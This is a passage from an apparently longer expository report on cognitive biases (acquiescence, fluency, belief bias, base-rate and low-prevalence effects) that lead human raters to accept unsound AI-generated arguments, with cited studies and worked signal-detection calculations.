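Acquiescence can also make unrelated judgments look correlated. Suppose raters answer "Is the answer correct?" and "Is the answer clearly explained?", and 20% always say yes to both. Among the rest, half say yes to each question, and the two judgments are unrelated. In the full data, the correlation between correctness and clarity is then 0.17 instead of zero. If the second question were "Is the explanation confusing?", with "no" counted as clear, the correlation would be −0.17. The wording alone could therefore lead a developer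 to conclude that clear answers tend to be right, or that they tend to be wrong.

Acquiescence affects the results of real surveys. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) covers 160 tests of agree-disagree measures of traits such as populism and sexism. Acquiescence could severely distort how strongly the measures were related, and it sometimes reversed the sign of the relationship.

In *True or False* (2019), 12,987 Brazilian pupils answered a questionnaire about their social and emotional skills. For each skill, half the statements described having it and half described lacking it. Scores from the statements about lacking a skill correlated almost twice as strongly with test results as scores from the statements about having it, and correcting for acquiescence narrowed the gap. One explanation is that weaker pupils said yes more often, which would raise their scores when yes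 meant having the skill and lower them when yes meant lacking it.

### Does a different question format help?

The usual advice is to replace agree-disagree questions with *construct-specific* ones, whose answers describe what the researcher wants to measure. A survey can ask people to rate their health from excellent to bad instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. Similarly, a rater could say how well an argument supports its conclusion, from "fully" to "not at all", which leaves no assertion to agree with.

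Saris and colleagues tested this advice in the European Social Survey. They estimated each question's quality, the share of variation in answers that reflects the opinion the question is meant to measure. In an experiment, people in 14 countries answered three questions about how doctors behave. For two of the questions, construct-specific versions had an average quality of about 0.75, compared with 0.18 to 0.40 for agree-disagree versions.

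The third question was whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Its construct-specific version scored only 0.21, no better than one agree-disagree version and worse than the other. Saris and colleagues think people did not know the answer. Many raters of expert-level AI output also lack the knowledge they need, and a better question format cannot supply it.

In *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), Lelkes and Weiss compared agree-disagree and construct-specific questions about political efficacy, people's sense that they can influence politics, from the 2012 American National Election Study. The construct-specific questions were no more reliable or valid, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. They conclude that either agree-disagree questions do little harm or changing the format does not cure acquiescence.

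The European evidence covers more topics and countries, so construct-specific questions are probably the better default. But that evidence does not show that these questions work by reducing acquiescence. In a second experiment by Saris and colleagues, about people's jobs, the construct-specific questions were better mainly because they produced less random error.

### Approval questions for raters of AI output

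The wording of an approval question determines which mistakes acquiescence causes. Suppose that half the arguments are sound, that 20% of raters say yes whatever is asked, and that the rest accept 80% of the sound arguments and 45% of the unsound ones. If the question is whether the argument contains an error, a "no" counts as acceptance.

| Question | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Accuracy |
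|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the argument valid?" | 84% | 56% | 64% |
| "Does it contain an error?" | 64% | 36% | 64% |

Accuracy is the same with both wordings, but raters accept 20 more bad arguments per hundred with the first and reject 20 more good ones per hundred with the second. A developer who uses only one wording cannot tell how much of the acceptance rate comes from yes-saying. Asking raters to choose between two answers would remove the option of saying yes.

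No published experiment appears to have asked human raters of AI output both an approval question and its reverse, so nobody knows what *a* is for them. Measuring it would be fairly cheap. If *a* were 5%, roughly 1,500 raters per version of the question, each judging one argument, would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

The closest experiment tested the effect of effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked "Is this correct?" Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they answered "incorrect". They answered "incorrect" less often than the other half, accepting more of the wrong figures and rejecting fewer of the right ones. This fits satisficing, since people avoided the answer that required more work. But the researchers never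 asked the reverse question, "Is this incorrect?", so the result does not distinguish yes-saying from trust in the AI.

Existing rating data cannot easily fill the gap. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, sampled recent papers on machine-generated text and found the question wording reported for only 8 of 51 human evaluations. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

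Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets in which they could check raters' consistency. In one, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The wording of the requests varied but the question stayed the same, so this result is evidence of unstable judgment but not of acquiescence. The less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings on average, whereas a habit of agreeing that things are harmful would have raised their ratings.

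Researchers have tested AI models with reversed questions, but the results are a poor guide to how people answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 37,975 question variations. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models in the 2025 study leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency. In the 2026 paper's own tests, some models were strongly inclined to say yes and others to say no.

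*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) comes closest to the worked example because it compares instructions to "detect errors in the response" and to "evaluate whether the response is valid". Under both wordings, AI judges caught more errors on average when "error" was the first option, though such changes barely affected the strongest models of the time. Human raters may react to the order of the options too, so a test of reversed questions should also vary which answer comes first.

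## Fluency: when an argument that reads easily seems valid

A judge who is neither credulous nor inclined to say yes may still accept a bad argument because of its fluency, the felt ease of reading or understanding it. Schwarz (2018) explains in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* that people notice how easy their thinking feels but are poor at telling why. A text may be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the lighting is bad or the reasoning is muddled, and the difficulty feels much the same in each case. In one experiment he cites, people expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when its instructions were in a hard-to-read font.

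People interpret the feeling of ease according to the question they are trying to answer. They take it as a sign that they have seen something before if they are judging familiarity, and as a sign that a claim is true if they are judging truth. According to Schwarz, people judge truth by asking whether a claim fits what they know, is coherent, has evidence behind it, is widely accepted and comes from a credible source. They can check each of these carefully or rely on how easy the claim is to process, which favors easy claims on all five.

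In 1999 Schwarz and Rolf Reber tested this with statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People called the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones more often.

### Repetition

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues, who had people rate the validity of true and false statements, then rate a mix of old and new ones two and four weeks later. The old statements seemed more valid than the new ones, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

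Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The uncorrected average was 0.57 standard deviations, but effects tended to be larger in small studies, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated an effect of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 64th percentile.

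The effect varied a good deal with how people first met the statements.

| Condition | Corrected effect |
|---|---|
| People judged truth at first reading | 0.10 |
| People did an unrelated task at first reading | 0.42 |
| People only read or listened at first | 0.47 |
| Trivia and other standard statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| True statements | 0.46 |
| False statements | 0.33 |
| No sign of whether the statement was true | 0.43 |
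| A sign that the statement was false | −0.18 |

The effect of repetition did not differ significantly between true and false statements, so repetition seems to make people more accepting of statements in general without helping them tell which are true. Warning people that some statements were false made no detectable difference to the effect, but marking particular statements as false reversed it on average.

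The most encouraging figure for judges of AI output is the 0.10 for people who assessed truth from the start, which is not reliably different from zero. A rater who knows from the outset that she must decide whether an argument is sound roughly resembles those people. If she scores tone first and correctness only later, she is closer to the people who did an unrelated task. The protection may also be short-lived, since Ye and colleagues cite evidence that it disappears after about two days.

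Fluency may not fully explain why repetition makes statements seem true. According to an alternative, the *referential theory*, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and people judge a statement true when those links are numerous and coherent. Evidence for fluency comes from studies that reversed the effect by leading participants to associate ease with falsehood. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that a claim will gain credibility when an AI restates it.

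### Whether knowledge protects the reader

In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made participants more likely to judge a statement true, even when they should have known whether it was. Early researchers had assumed that this happens only when people don't know the answer. Fazio and colleagues concluded that fluency can lead people to answer "true" before they consult their knowledge. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues that people consult their knowledge before they rely on fluency.

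The disagreement is easiest to see in a simplified model. Let *K* be the probability that a reader retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the probability that fluency makes her say "true", and *G* the probability that she guesses "true" if she has neither to go on. For a false statement, the probability that she says "true" is

$$\text{knowledge first: } (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

$$\text{fluency first: } F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

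Suppose that *G* is 0.5 and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.2. If a reader has no relevant knowledge, her chance of judging a false statement true rises from 55% to 60% in both models. If she retrieves the right answer 80% of the time, it rises from 11% to 12% in the model where knowledge comes first, and from 19% to 28% in the model where fluency comes first.

Refined versions of the two models fitted seven older data sets about equally well, so the 2025 paper added a sharper test, in which 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd ones. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the absurd ones, and the knowledge-first model fitted these results much better. In a second experiment, 126 students received either a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. The helpful hints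 greatly improved their accuracy but did not reduce the repetition effect.

People therefore seem to put knowledge first when they can retrieve it, but repetition made even absurd claims slightly more believable. Under either model, a judge who lacks the relevant knowledge has no protection from this effect.

### True statements and valid inferences

These experiments concern the truth of single statements, but a judge of arguments must also decide whether the conclusion follows. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. An invalid argument can consist entirely of true statements, as in "All robins are birds, and no robins are bats, so no birds are bats." If "bats" is changed to "eagles", the premises are still true but the conclusion is false. The AI's argument that 1,001 is prime also had true premises but was invalid.

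Fluency would help judges if valid inferences felt easier than invalid ones. Morsanyi and Handley (2012), in *Logic feels so good-I like it!*, argued that they do. On their account, a valid conclusion fits smoothly into the mental picture a reader builds from the premises, which feels slightly pleasant. In four experiments, they asked people how much they liked the conclusions of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. People liked valid conclusions more. The effect shrank when participants attributed their feelings to background music, as one would expect if they were relying on a feeling.

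Karl Christoph Klauer and Henrik Singmann noticed a flaw in the design. Each conclusion had appeared only in a valid syllogism or only in an invalid one, so people might simply have preferred some conclusions for their content. Klauer and Singmann showed people the conclusions without premises and found the same pattern of liking as with the full syllogisms. When they assigned conclusions to valid and invalid syllogisms at random, validity made no difference to how much people liked them.

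These experiments were in German and had not reproduced the original result, so in *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, Singmann, Klauer and Kellen (2014) tried again with English speakers. Twenty-two people who saw the original pairings liked valid conclusions more than invalid ones, while 57 people who saw randomised pairings did not.

In *Logic Brightens My Day*, Trippas, Handley and colleagues then balanced the content and still found that people rated sentences as more likable, and even as physically brighter, when the sentences followed logically from the ones before. But the wording also differed, because the conclusion matched the premises in its use of words such as "some" and "no" only in the valid arguments.

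In *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?*, Meyer-Grant, Cruz and colleagues separated the effects of wording and validity in five preregistered experiments. Some of their invalid arguments had matching wording, like the one about robins and bats. In the two experiments on syllogisms, people liked these about as much as valid arguments, with differences of 0.08 and 0.00 standard deviations, neither significant. The liking effects were larger when vague instructions let people think they should consider logic.

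The same participants later rated how valid the arguments were, which is closer to a judge's task. Validity made some difference, with standardised effects of 0.41 and 0.31 in the two experiments. Among invalid arguments, matching wording made seven to nine times as much difference, with effects of 2.74 and 2.68. The participants were ordinary people judging arguments about made-up categories, so a mathematician reading a proof should do far better. Still, the participants were trying to judge logic and mostly responded to surface form. Meyer-Grant and colleagues suggest that matching wording may make an argument easier to read. If so, fluency influenced the ratings even though it was a poor guide to validity.

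Some people may have a better feel for logic than others. *People Like Logical Truth* reports that participants who did better on an explicit logic task also liked logically true cases more, whether or not the wording matched.

Valerie Thompson and colleagues tested the role of fluency in reasoning more directly in 2013. People gave a quick first answer to a problem, rated how right it felt, and then had time to reconsider. The faster an answer came to mind, the more right it felt and the less people rethought it. Making the problems harder to read did not change how right the answers felt. This suggests that clean formatting matters less to people judging arguments than how quickly a verdict comes to mind. They may therefore be least likely to check an argument that immediately strikes them as valid.

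### Belief bias as a rival explanation

A judge may also accept a bad argument because she agrees with its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Singmann and colleagues illustrate it with two syllogisms that use invented categories. In the first, no ice creams are vons and some vons are hot, so some ice creams are not hot. In the second, no expensive things are mets and some mets are diamonds, so some diamonds are not expensive. People are more likely to accept the first, although only the second is valid.

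Deans-Browne and Singmann studied the same bias in arguments like those on social media, in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. Participants rated how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated an argument for each. Good arguments offered statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that participants could tell good arguments from bad, but that their agreement with the claim affected their ratings about three times as much as the argument's quality did. The ratio would presumably be smaller if the bad arguments had been worse or if participants had held weaker opinions.

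Familiar beliefs are also easy to process, so belief bias and fluency are hard to separate. One of Deans-Browne and Singmann's comparisons comes close to separating them. They wrote inconsistent arguments for left-wing and right-wing conclusions using essentially the same sentences in a different order. Participants on both the left and the right preferred the version that matched their politics. Prose quality cannot explain this preference, because it was nearly the same in both versions.

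*Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) reports an earlier signal detection analysis in which people were better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they held stronger beliefs about them. Another analysis of the same data gave a different result.

Which bias matters more probably depends on the subject. Most people have no prior opinion on whether 1,001 is prime, so wording and polish can influence them more. On abortion or gun control, a judge's opinions may well influence the verdict more than the writing does.

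### Length, jargon and confident tone

AI systems can easily produce long, technical and confident explanations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to the length and tone of such explanations. The 301 participants saw a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and the researchers picked questions on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Few participants had the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves.

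Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated language models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. The researchers then had the models write explanations in three lengths and with three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. The expressed confidence also affected how confident people were. When it matched the model's internal estimate of its chance of being right, people's confidence became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

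The effect of length may arise because people assume that a longer explanation is backed by better reasons. Fluency does not explain the effect, because longer explanations take more work to read.

Jargon also makes a text harder to read. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants and found that jargon sometimes made explanations more satisfying even though people understood them less well. Readers assumed the jargon filled gaps in explanations that would otherwise seem incomplete. When people tried to produce their own explanation, they overrated poor explanations with jargon by less.

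Other research finds that jargon puts people off. In *Jargon Kills Interest in Science*, a press release carried by Lab Manager, the researcher, Shulman, says that people find easier text more persuasive and become more supportive of the technologies it describes. Cruz and Lombrozo try to reconcile such conflicting results in *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*. If readers mainly use jargon to fill gaps in an explanation, it should help incomplete explanations most. Jargon would then help unsound AI arguments more than sound ones, which would lower human judges' sensitivity.

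### Ease as a reasonable cue

Relying on fluency is sometimes justified. Schwarz points out that material is easier to process when it is coherent and fits what the reader already knows, and both are reasonable signs of a good argument. People find statements they know to be true easier to read than statements they know to be false. But the difference disappears when they don't know which are true, so the ease reflects what readers already believe. A judge can therefore use fluency to notice that a claim conflicts with what she knows, but not to check facts she never learned.

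A similar defence applies to believing repeated claims. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that believing them improves accuracy if the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. A witness who misspeaks once will probably not misspeak in the same way again, so a repeated statement is less likely to be a slip. This reasoning works poorly for an AI that makes a false claim in an argument's introduction and repeats it in the conclusion. The second statement depends on the first, so it adds almost no evidence.

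### When every argument is polished

Fluency effects may depend on contrast. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), Newman, Garry and colleagues asked people to judge difficult trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Some claims came with a related photo, like a bowl of macadamia nuts, which gave no evidence either way.

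In three experiments in which each person saw claims both with and without photos, related photos lowered the criterion by an average of 0.16, making people more willing to answer "true", but had no consistent effect on sensitivity. In two further experiments with 602 people, each person saw claims either all with photos or all without, and the estimated shift was only −0.02. Its confidence interval, from −0.11 to 0.07, excludes a shift as large as 0.16. Newman and colleagues conclude that people respond to ease only when it differs from what they have come to expect.

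If the same is true of prose, a judge who reads only polished AI text should stop giving it credit for polish. This is far from certain, since nobody in these experiments read an argument. Even for repetition, Ye and colleagues found only five effect sizes from studies that compared separate groups of people, too few to settle the question. The contrast in fluency also returns whenever a judge sees work from several models, or human and AI work together. In the comparisons used for RLHF, a rater sees two answers side by side, so she can compare their fluency directly.

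Even perfectly uniform polish makes judges less accurate, because it removes whatever information fluency gave them about soundness. Suppose a judge's *d'* from content alone is 1.0, and that sound arguments by human writers read more easily than unsound ones by half a standard deviation. She favors neither verdict and gives ease half as much weight as content, which is the best weight for human writing if the two cues are independent. She then uses the same weights to judge other arguments, half of them sound.

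| How well written the arguments are | *d'* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound ones read more easily by half a standard deviation | 1.12 | 71% |
| All read equally easily | 1.00 | 69% |
| Ease varies but is unrelated to soundness | 0.89 | 67% |
| Unsound ones read more easily by half a standard deviation | 0.67 | 63% |

If all the arguments are equally polished, she loses only two percentage points, because ease of reading was already a weak cue. She loses eight points if the unsound arguments are the better written ones. A stricter standard would not help her, just as it would not help Ruth. To do better, she would have to give less weight to how easily an argument reads, or know more about its subject.

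## How a leaning towards acceptance changes what judges let through

Truth bias, acquiescence and fluency can each make a judge accept more unsound arguments, usually along with more sound ones. The harm depends on how many of the arguments are unsound.

### Three formulas

Let π be the share of the arguments that are sound. If a judge has a hit rate of *h* and a false acceptance rate of *f*, her acceptance rate is

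$$A = \pi h + (1-\pi) f$$

She is right when she accepts a sound argument or rejects an unsound one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi h + (1-\pi)(1-f)$$

Anyone who relies on the arguments she accepts will also want to know how many of those are sound. Accepted sound arguments make up πh of the total and accepted arguments of both kinds make up *A*, so

$$\text{share of accepted arguments that are sound} = \frac{\pi h}{A}$$

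Doctors call the same figure for a medical test its positive predictive value, and it is easy to confuse with the hit rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mammograms that detect 80% of breast cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet some physicians put the figure at 80%.

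### One judge in different settings

Suppose Ines accepts 90% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones, which gives her a *d'* of 1.28 and a criterion of −0.64. She judges arguments from three sources that differ only in how often their arguments are sound.

| | 10% sound | 50% sound | 95% sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's accuracy | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| Share of accepted arguments that are sound | 17% | 64% | 97% |
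| Share of unsound arguments that she accepts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a judge who accepts everything | 10% | 50% | 95% |

(Her acceptance rate happens to equal her accuracy in each column, because she accepts exactly half of the unsound arguments.)

Ines's accuracy is higher in the last column only because more of the arguments there are sound, and she judges sound arguments better than unsound ones. Of every 1,000 arguments from the most reliable source, 950 are sound and 50 are unsound. She accepts 855 of the sound ones and 25 of the unsound ones, so 97% of what she accepts is sound. But she still accepts half of the unsound arguments, and nearly four in five of her rejections are mistakes.

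A judge who accepted every argument without reading it would be seven percentage points more accurate than Ines. A developer who chose judges by accuracy would therefore replace her with that judge, and twice as many unsound arguments would get through.

The table also shows why judges' accuracy in experiments where half the answers are wrong, as they are in most consultancy experiments, doesn't predict their accuracy where errors are rare. Ines would score 70% in such an experiment, but higher in one of the other two settings and lower in the other. If the experimenters report *h* and *f* separately, anyone can put them into the formulas with a different π. A developer who knows *h* and *f* can also estimate π from the acceptance rate. Both calculations work only if *h* and *f* stay the same in the new setting. Training a model on Ines's approval could raise *f*, and so could a change in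 π.

### The Park-Levine model

The Park-Levine formula from research on lying is the same accuracy formula, with truths and lies in place of sound and unsound arguments. Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine published it in 2001. As Levine notes in *Deception and Deception Detection*, it makes accuracy a linear function of the share of messages that are true, which is easier to see after rearranging it:

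$$\text{accuracy} = (1-f) + \pi\,(h + f - 1)$$

The line slopes upwards if *h* + *f* is more than 1, which happens exactly when the criterion *c* is negative. So accuracy rises with the share of sound arguments if the judge leans towards acceptance, falls if she leans towards rejection, and stays the same if she has no leaning. For Ines, each ten-point rise in π adds four points of accuracy. For the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's lie-detection data, it would add 1.4 points.

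Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the prediction in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). They varied the proportion of truths and lies in a task where people talked to each other. Accuracy rose with the share of truths in all three experiments (average correlation 0.61), both for judges who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched. The model therefore predicts overall accuracy fairly well in that kind of task. However, the judges may have had little chance to learn how common lies were, and *h* and *f* might have changed if they had.

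The formula also affects how to read experiments on warnings. Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that suspicion makes people less accurate about truths and more accurate about lies, and that the gains and losses average out. This holds when half the messages are lies. Suppose a warning lowers both *h* and *f* by ten points. Accuracy does not change if half the arguments are sound, but it falls by nine points if 95% are sound and rises by eight if 10% are.

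### Where the criterion should be

Whether such a warning is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error as well as on π. Let *C*<sub>FA</sub> be the cost of a false acceptance and *C*<sub>FR</sub> the cost of a false rejection. After reading an argument, the judge has some impression *x* of how well supported it is. The likelihood ratio *L* is how probable that impression is for a sound argument, divided by how probable it is for an unsound one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the argument is sound are

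$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid x)}{P(\text{unsound} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times L$$

Accepting the argument has an expected cost of *P*(unsound | *x*) × *C*<sub>FA</sub>, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *P*(sound | *x*) × *C*<sub>FR</sub>. The judge should accept if accepting costs less, which means if

$$L > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FR}}$$

If 95% of the arguments are sound and the two errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1/19. The judge should then lean strongly towards acceptance, accepting even an argument that looks bad unless unsound arguments are more than 19 times as likely as sound ones to give that impression. If a false acceptance is instead 19 times as bad as a false rejection, the right-hand side is 1, and the judge should not lean either way.

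When both sets of impressions follow bell curves with equal spread, the best criterion equals the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by *d'*. For Ines, this gives −2.94 / 1.28 = −2.30 with equal costs and 0 with the 19-to-1 costs. The next table shows how she would do with each criterion on 1,000 arguments, 950 of them sound. A false rejection costs 1 unit.

| Criterion | Unsound arguments accepted | Accuracy | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a false acceptance costs 19 |
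|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 95.0% | 50 | 950 |
| −2.30 | 95% | 95.1% | 49 | 905 |
| −0.64 (her own) | 50% | 88.0% | 120 | 570 |
| 0 | 26% | 73.9% | 261 | 496 |

When both kinds of error count equally, Ines does best by accepting 95% of the unsound arguments, which makes her a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than if she accepted everything. She would have to be much more skilled for her checking to be worth the time. When the errors are weighted 19 to 1, judging without a leaning nearly halves her total weighted error compared with accepting everything, although it gives her the lowest accuracy in the table.

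A leaning is therefore a bias only if it differs from the best one given the base rate and how harmful each kind of error is. Ines's criterion of −0.64 would be ideal if 69% of the arguments were sound and both errors were equally harmful. It would also be ideal if 95% were sound and a false acceptance were about eight times as harmful as a false rejection. If the errors are equally harmful, she is too lenient when half the arguments are sound and too strict when 95% are, even though she accepts half of the unsound ones.

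People can also lean too far towards rejection. *Beyond AI advice* covers ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, it was right in about 62% of cases. People switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Taking these rates as *h* and *f*, *d'* is 0.43 and the criterion is 0.63, whereas the best criterion would be about −1.1 if both kinds of error were equally bad. People were right in roughly 52% of the disagreements and would have been right in 62% if they had always switched. The two errors are unlikely to be equally bad when diagnosing skin cancer, but the gap between the actual and best criteria is large. These people had already settled on their own answer, whereas a judge reading an AI's argument about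 an unfamiliar subject often has not.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

So far, Ines has accepted the same fractions of sound and unsound arguments in every setting. Research on visual search suggests that real judges' fractions would vary between settings. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

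Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time and 30% of targets that appeared 1% of the time. Experts are also susceptible. In a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, specialists missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The effect can be especially strong for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time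 but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People miss rare targets mainly because their criterion changes. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards answering "not there" by 1.80 between-person standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction of the shift is very consistent.

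We can apply this to judges by treating an unsound argument as the target. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight this way, with inaccurate or unfair outputs as the targets. A miss in visual search then corresponds to a false acceptance, and the prevalence effect predicts that judges will accept a larger share of unsound arguments as these become rarer.

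The rise in misses from 7% to 30% is a shift of 0.95 on the *z* scale. If Ines's criterion moved that far when she switched from the half-sound source to the 95%-sound one, her *f* would rise from 50% to 83% and her *h* from 90% to 99%. Of the 50 unsound arguments in every 1,000, 41 would get through instead of 25. Her accuracy would be 95% instead of 88%, so anyone tracking it would think she had improved. Her shift might be smaller, since Wolfe's targets fell to 1% and hers only to 5%.

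Some of this shift is consistent with the formula for the best criterion. When unsound arguments become rare, a judge who wants to be right as often as possible should become more lenient. But in screening for cancer, weapons or dangerous code, a miss is usually far worse than a false alarm, and judges who adjust out of habit to how often targets appear don't account for that.

### Committees and feedback

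Adding judges may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote of a group missed even more. Majority voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If three judges each accepted 83% of unsound arguments, and their errors were independent, a majority of them would accept 92%.

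Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on a platform where people label medical images for AI training and get feedback from images with known answers. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were always cancerous, while in the feedback images the share was either 20% or 50%. People missed fewer cancerous cells when the feedback share was 50%. Their criterion for calling a cell cancerous evidently depended on how common cancer seemed from the feedback as well as on its actual frequency.

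Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each decision also makes the prevalence effect larger. They suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the habit of saying so. The same could happen to Ines. If someone checked her rejections from the 95%-sound source, she would learn that most were wrong, and she might reasonably conclude that she should reject less.

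Two other explanations would call for different remedies. Wolfe's model includes a second threshold for how long people search before giving up, and they may give up sooner when they seldom find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses to lapses of attention, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. Both explanations seem plausible for someone checking a long proof. Telling her to demand stronger evidence would do little good if she had stopped reading before the faulty step.

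### Does the same happen with written arguments?

The evidence on written material is thinner, and some of it points the other way. *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* (Orchinik, 2024) supports a prevalence effect. People were randomly given news feeds in which most headlines were true or most were false. They made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever kind was rarer, so after many true headlines they were more likely to believe a false one. A preprint of the same research, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, includes a replication with incentives. Orchinik's modelling suggests that people's first intuitions adapted to the feed and partly carried over to a new one. A judge who moved from an AI's easy answers to its hard ones might likewise stay too trusting for a while.

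Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite. Their participants acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 proposals for scientific studies. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have let through earlier. In a simpler version, people who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call purple ones blue, even when the researchers instructed and paid them to be consistent. If judges of arguments behaved this way, they would become stricter as unsound arguments became rarer and start to reject sound ones over trivial faults.

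Feedback may explain the difference. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments by Lyu and others in which people sorted items into categories. When a category became rare, people applied it more broadly if they got no feedback and more narrowly if they did. If so, raters who regularly see the right answers would become more lenient as errors became rarer, while raters who never see them might become stricter. The kind of judgment may matter too. A headline is true or false regardless of the other headlines, but people have no fixed line between ethical and unethical and may judge each case by comparing it with others. An argument's soundness is more like a headline's truth in this respect, which is some reason to expect judges of arguments to follow the headline pattern.

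None of these experiments asked people to judge arguments. Researchers could use Evans's design to do so by hiding the same unsound arguments in a set that is half sound and in a set that is 95% sound, then comparing how many the judges accept in each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *f* from 50% to 65%, they would need about 170 independent verdicts on unsound arguments in each setting. For the 95%-sound set, judges would have to read about 3,400 arguments, which would take nearly 570 hours at ten minutes each.

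## One AI adviser: deference to a system that is usually right

A judge often has only one AI's answer and a general idea that the AI is usually right. If she leans towards accepting the answer, the cause may be *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Once she has provisionally accepted the answer, she may also show *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

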